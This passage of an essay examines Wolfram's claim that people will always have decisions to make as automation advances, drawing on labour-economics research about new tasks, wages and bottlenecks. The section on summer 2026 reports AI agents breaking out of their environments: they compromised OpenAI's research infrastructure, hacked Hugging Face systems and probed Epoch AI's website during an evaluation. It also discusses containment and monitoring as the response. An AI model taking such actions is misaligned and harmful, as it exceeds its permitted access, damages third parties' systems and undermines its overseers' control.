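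All this is consistent with Wolfram's view that people supply the questions, but it doesn't test that view, because OpenAI hasn't reported letting the model choose what to work on. In a fair test, a model would propose research questions, and mathematicians would rate them alongside questions from other mathematicians without knowing which were which. The release also suggests that people may not need to choose problems very often, since the model made thousands of attempts on one batch.

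### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the agents had also hacked systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) on the latest models it intended to release.

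On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities. It moved work on Astra into more secure environments, and the computing power allocated to such models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers used much of the spare capacity for other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. The total amount of training OpenAI tracked therefore hardly changed, even though people had decided to restrict work on Astra.

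The July pause is probably the best recent example of Wolfram's argument from surprise. The agents did something their developers hadn't intended, the existing safeguards didn't prevent it, and people had to decide what to do next. They also had to weigh slower research against the risk of another incident, which is a choice of values. The August restrictions fit the argument less well, because OpenAI already had a written framework describing which dangerous capabilities to look for.

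Poor containment is a rival explanation for the July incident. Developers test agents in isolated environments because they expect some agents to try things they shouldn't. If the isolation had worked, the agents could have behaved just as unpredictably without harming anyone. OpenAI's response fits this explanation. It strengthened its environments and extended its monitoring, then resumed training without needing a way to predict everything its agents would do.

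A defender of Wolfram could reply that containment fails for the reason he gives, because engineers can't check every way a system's parts interact, as with the valves in the water system. This is possible, but people also leave gaps because of haste, cost or mistakes, and an incident alone doesn't show why a gap was left. To support the reply, investigators would have to show that a careful search with the available tools couldn't have found the gap.

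In November, Epoch AI reported three incidents from October in which agents tried to exploit weaknesses in its website during another organisation's safety evaluation. By then, everyone running such tests already had good reason to expect agents to act outside their intended environment.

Part of the response could have been automatic. A program can stop training as soon as an agent contacts a forbidden system, and Anthropic's monitor already blocks individual actions without waiting for a person. Deciding when to restart is harder to automate, because someone has to set the acceptable level of risk. OpenAI's staff could make that decision in July because they still controlled the computers the agents ran on.

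## Whether the need for people lasts as automation improves

Even if Wolfram is right that there will always be a frontier where choices remain, people might have very little to do there. How much they have to do depends on whether new situations keep appearing and how long each one needs a person.

### Counting open situations

Suppose 100 new kinds of situation arise in an industry each year, and each needs a person until engineers automate it. The average number that need a person at any time is the number that arise per year multiplied by the average delay, in years, before they are automated. With a delay of two years, the average is 200. With a delay of one week, it is 100/52, or about 2. If machines can handle every new kind as soon as it arises, none needs a person, although 100 still arise every year.

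The claim that "there will always be another one" can therefore be true even when people have almost nothing to do. With a delay of one hour, the average number of situations waiting for a person is about 0.01, so about 99% of the time there are none.

New situations could also arise faster, but with a delay of one week, 10,400 new kinds would have to arise every year to keep 200 open. Irreducibility may be a reason to think that new kinds will never stop arising, but it doesn't determine how often they arise or how long the delay lasts. The count also leaves out how much work each kind involves. Connecting telephone calls was one kind of work and employed huge numbers of people, while another kind might occupy one engineer for an afternoon.

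Organisations cause some of the delay. The AI as Normal Technology talk predicts that reorganising work around AI will take decades, and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. It makes an exception for a break with past patterns, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves. If this is right, people will keep much of their present work for a long time. But a company that starts out with AI has no old procedures to replace, so its delays could be much shorter.

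Someone judging a single system can record when staff first handled each new kind of case and when the program took it over. Those dates give the number of new kinds that arrive each year and the average delay before the program handles them. If arrivals rose from 40 to 60 a year while the average delay fell from twelve months to three, the number of kinds that staff still handle would eventually fall from 40 to 15. The intervention rates that companies publish are snapshots, so they can't show such a trend.

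An open situation gives someone a role in deciding, but not necessarily a job or a living wage. A juror helps decide a case but usually receives far too little to live on. A warehouse worker who follows a computer's instructions all day has a job, perhaps a well-paid one, but decides almost nothing. Most of the historical and economic evidence concerns jobs and wages, so it tests Wolfram's claim about choices only indirectly.

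### What the census shows

In an afterword to his 2023 essay, Wolfram uses United States census records of occupations since 1850. The largest change in such records is the decline of farming. According to Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), agriculture provided 40% of US employment at the start of the twentieth century and provides less than 2% today. Most people who would once have farmed now do something else. Deming and colleagues also found that the mix of occupations changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any other period in nearly 150 years. This suggests that computers had not disrupted work unusually fast by then, but the period ended five years before ChatGPT was released.

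Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, studied new kinds of work more directly by comparing successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles, which its staff use to classify the answers people write on census forms. The Bureau had added titles such as "airplane designer" in 1950, "fingernail technician" in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. The researchers estimated that roughly 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940.

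The Bureau adds a title only when enough people report it. It added "sommelier" in 2010, although restaurants had employed sommeliers long before. So this figure isn't quite the share of workers in jobs that did not exist in 1940, though people often describe it that way.

The 60% is also an estimate, because the Bureau doesn't publish the number of workers with each title. If 10 of the 200 titles in a broad occupation were new, the researchers assumed that 5% of its workers had new titles. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) avoided this assumption in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* by using workers' own descriptions of their jobs from confidential census surveys. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, while the older method gave about a third. If the older method overstated the share since 1940 by the same proportion, the 60% would fall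 to about 33%. The overstatement may be smaller over the longer period, because the older titles have had more time to attract workers.

Even the lower figures show that new work has been important, but not that it will continue, because a census counts only the jobs that people hold. A new task given to a machine from the start would not appear on a census form. Autor and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that they could not measure new machine tasks. An industry could therefore create a hundred new tasks, give ninety to machines and appear in the records only as a source of ten new jobs.

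Past delays before automation were also long. Switchboard operators, Wolfram's own example, had decades of work before AT&T introduced mechanical switching in one US city after another between 1920 and 1940. Once a city changed over, the number of local operators fell by 50% to 80% within a decade. If a machine had been able to connect calls as soon as telephones appeared, there would have been hardly any operators.

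In the 2024 paper, Autor and colleagues tested something like Wolfram's cycle of lost and new jobs by comparing the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. Some patents improve what an occupation produces, such as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails. Others replace workers' tasks, such as a 1976 patent for processing mail automatically. New job titles appeared in occupations where inventions improved what workers produced. Inventions that replaced tasks reduced employment in the affected occupations without leading to new titles there.

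This is evidence against the idea that automation itself creates replacement work, although automating one occupation might still create jobs in another. The researchers also found signs that the job-destroying effect has grown stronger since 1980 while the job-creating effect has not. They warn, however, that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion.

### A race between automation and new tasks

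In 2018 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published a model of how people could keep working while automation continued indefinitely. In their model, the economy produces everything by combining tasks. Automation moves older tasks from people to machines, while inventors keep adding new ones that only people can do at first.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, numbered from oldest to newest, and machines do the first 60. This year machines take over tasks 61 and 62. Inventors also add tasks 101 and 102, which make tasks 1 and 2 obsolete. Machines now do tasks 3 to 62 and people do tasks 63 to 102, so the split is still 60 to 40. The split can stay the same forever, even though machines eventually take over each task.

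The model also includes a mechanism that can keep the split steady. When machines take over many tasks, labour becomes cheaper, so businesses gain less from automating the next task and more from creating new work for people. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that if machines are cheap enough compared with labour, every task ends up automated.

The result depends on new tasks going to people first. If machines could do tasks 101 and 102 immediately, people would have 38 tasks left after one year and none after twenty. This resembles what the economist Daniel Susskind calls task encroachment, in which machines take over more and more tasks and labour's share of income falls towards zero. That share has fallen by about six percentage points in the United States since the early 2000s, which could mean that automation has outpaced the creation of new tasks.

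In the past, new tasks went to people first because most machines did one fixed thing, so someone had to work out how to do a new task before an engineer could build a machine for it. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues similarly attribute the value of new work to the expertise it requires, which is scarce because it is new. Their data fit this explanation, since workers in jobs introduced after 2000 earned nearly 5% more than similar workers in jobs that existed in 1970, while those in jobs from the 1970s earned slightly less.

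A general-purpose AI system weakens this reason, because nobody has to build a new machine for each task. If one copy of the system learns a new task, every other copy can have the skill immediately. People could still be the first to do a new task where learning it requires practice that nobody has recorded, such as handling an unfamiliar material. How often this happens has to be learned from evidence, because it doesn't follow from irreducibility.

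### Whether human tasks have an upper limit

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) comes closest to expressing Wolfram's claim in economic terms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. The paper divides work into very small tasks that differ in complexity, and suggests measuring a task's complexity by the number of operations a machine needs to perform it. In its model, machines can at any time do every task below some threshold of complexity, and the threshold rises as computing improves.

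If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some will always be too complex for machines. If there is a limit, machines will eventually pass it and be able to do every task.

New jobs do not change this, because Korinek and Suh treat them as new combinations of old tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, which Wolfram also mentions. Prompt engineers decide what output they want, write a request, read the result and judge whether to try again, all of which people did long before language models. A machine that can do each of these tasks and keep track of the overall plan can do the new job as soon as it appears.

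Wages in the model depend on how scarce labour is compared with machinery. For example, an economy might have one unit of labour and nine units of machinery, where a unit of either does the same amount of any task it can do. Total output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, because plenty of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. If machines can do half the tasks, they do 18 units of each, while people do only the other half and do 2 units of each, so total output is 3.6.

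| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines do their tasks in abundance and the tasks left to people limit total output. Later it lowers wages, because the same number of people compete to do fewer tasks. Once 90% of tasks are automated, people can do as much of each remaining task as machines do of each automated one. Labour is then no longer scarce, and a person earns only what a unit of machinery earns, even though the other 10% of tasks still require people.

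More machinery delays this fall in wages. With 99 units of machinery instead of nine, labour stays scarce until machines can do 99% of tasks. When machines can do 90% of tasks, wages are about 30 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

Even if the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, so that some tasks always remain for people, wages may not keep rising forever. Suppose each tenfold rise in the automation threshold halves the share of tasks left for people. The stock of machinery then only has to roughly double each time to keep labour as scarce as before, and wages can keep rising forever. But if complex tasks are much rarer, the first tenfold rise might reduce the share from 37% to 0.005%, and the next to practically nothing, in which case wages can't keep rising forever.

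Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** Human tasks have no upper limit, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. Output and wages rise forever, at about the pace of the past century in advanced countries.
- **AGI within 20 years:** Human tasks have an upper limit. Growth is much faster, but wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation.
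- **AGI within five years:** The same happens sooner. The two dates come from an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.
- **A burst of automation:** AI quickly takes over many tasks, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

These simulations show what follows from different assumptions about complexity. They can't show which scenario is most likely, because nobody has measured how complex all human tasks are. They also treat all workers alike. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, they found that automation could leave an ever smaller group of superstars with rising wages while most people's labour lost much of its value.

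The limit in Korinek and Suh's model applies to tasks that people can do, so irreducibility doesn't favour the scenarios without a limit, even though the world never runs out of computations. They expect a limit because a brain has finite computing power. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 80 years of thought come to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and every task that one person could ever complete fits within that total.

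Rule 30's pattern never ends, but a person updating one cell per second would reach only about step 50,000 in 80 years. Later steps add work for machines but not for an unaided person.

A machine with enough computing power and the right program could choose which computations are worth doing, because a person makes that choice with the same finite brain. This answers a possible defense of Wolfram, that people only have to choose the computations, not do them. Who has the authority to choose doesn't depend on the complexity of the task.

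A limit also doesn't mean full automation is close. Nobody knows how to reproduce everything the brain does with the same number of operations, so machines might need many more, or a method nobody has found.

### What an hour of work could be worth

Even if machines could do all work, people could still earn something because their work would free computing power for other uses. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI systems can do every kind of valuable work if they have enough computing power, and that this power keeps growing. It finds that pay settles above zero but no higher than the cost of the computing that could replace the worker, since an employer who had to pay more would use the machine.

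For example, suppose replacing a person takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what a single high-end AI processor can perform at low precision. If the processor costs $3 an hour to rent (an assumed price), an employer would pay the person at most $3 an hour, less than half the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

The brain might be equivalent to far more computing than that. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, replacing the person would take 1,000 processors and cost $3,000 an hour, which is more than almost anyone earns. Estimates of the brain's computing power are therefore very little help in judging whether the limit would allow a living wage.

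If a $3 processor could replace any worker, employers would rent far more processors and push the price up. In Restrepo's model, when a shortage of computing power holds back automation, the price of computing falls as capacity grows but levels off above zero. Brains and machines may also need very different numbers of operations for the same task. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a brain may use the equivalent of billions.

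Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI, as long as labour and computing are the only scarce resources. This is compatible with the collapse in wages that Korinek and Suh find, because they measure the fall from the peak, while Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which computers do none of the work. In the table above, wages fall from 4.3 to 1.0 as automation spreads, but 1.0 is also what people earned before machines could do anything.

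Restrepo argues that people could always set up a zone without AGI and work there as they did before. They would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, but Korinek and Suh find that a fixed supply can lower wages. So even if people produced as much as before, some might be unable to afford rent. A living wage would then depend partly on who owns the land and the computers, or on how governments share out the income from them.

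In Restrepo's model, labour's share of total income falls towards zero, even if wages hold steady. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ operations a second each together amount to 8 × 10²⁴, about 8,000 times the 10²¹ he gives for the world's computers, based on a 2023 estimate. He cites another estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Human work would then be far less than a billionth of a billionth of the total. People might live as well as before, but the economy would hardly change if they all stopped working.

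### Comparative advantage and bottlenecks

Economists often argue that people will keep some work even if machines are better at everything, because a machine that does one thing can't do another at the same time. Suppose a machine can design 10 parts or answer 20 letters in an hour, while a person can design one part or answer 10 letters. If the person spends an hour answering 10 letters, the machine has an extra half hour to design five more parts. The person has a comparative advantage in letters, so hiring them makes sense as long as an hour of their work costs less than those five parts are worth.

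In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this argument. The argument is a good reason to expect people to have some paid work, as long as computing is scarce and hiring a person costs little beyond their wage, but it doesn't guarantee how much the work pays. If an extra hour of machine time costs $3, the person saves the employer only $1.50. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which tractors first made less important and then eliminated from farming. Horses could still pull ploughs, but many were no longer worth the cost of feeding.

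People also keep work, at least for a time, when they do tasks that the rest of a process has to wait for. Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that demand for radiologists has since grown, partly because the population is ageing, even though US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide how urgent each case is, tell others the results and sign the reports.

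If reading scans takes 60% of a radiologist's time and a program takes over all of it, the radiologist can handle two and a half times as many patients, but must still do the remaining work before any report goes out. The occupation and its role in decisions survive, but hospitals will need fewer radiologists unless the number of scans also grows about two and a half times.

There is also a reason to automate such tasks, because removing the delay speeds up the whole process. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if that work expands too or becomes ever more valuable. He proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Suppose each product needs one design and one inspection, and people can inspect only 1,000 products a day. Once machines produce 1,000 designs a day, more designs are useless without more inspections. The value of an inspection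 therefore rises until it is worth using machines to inspect too. Even if people have a comparative advantage in inspection, they won't remain the only inspectors, because a fixed number of inspectors would stop the economy from growing.

Workers may earn very high wages for tasks that machines cannot yet do. If a better algorithm suddenly makes the last of those tasks automatable, their pay can drop at once. High pay for such a task is therefore poor evidence that people will keep doing it.

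Restrepo lists "decision making" as an example of bottleneck work. If he is right, machines will eventually do much of the work that Wolfram expects people to keep. His list is only illustrative, though, and his model concerns who produces decisions, not who has the right to make or overrule them. A law or an owner's residual control rights could preserve a person's authority even if a machine did all the analysis.

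### Work that people decide to keep

Restrepo thinks people may keep work that isn't a bottleneck, such as hospitality, live performance and perhaps judging court cases. The economy can grow without more of this work, so computing power may be more useful elsewhere. People could have stable jobs for a long time, but their pay would stay below the cost of replacing them and would not rise with the rest of the economy.

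People may also refuse to automate some jobs, even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, labour could stay scarce and wages could keep growing even after full automation became technically possible. Slowing automation could similarly help workers, but society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

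Restrepo doubts that people will insist on a human when a machine does much better. He asks whether parents would keep sick children from superior AI treatment because it lacked "the human touch". His objection is strong for medicine, where most people care mainly about the result. It is weaker for courts, because defendants may want a judge answerable to the same laws, and voters may not accept a machine's authority to send people to prison.

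If the public wants human judges for these reasons, judges could keep their role in deciding, their jobs and their usually good wages even after machines become better at predicting reoffending or applying precedent. But this would last only as long as people were willing to pay for human judges and legislators kept the law that required them.
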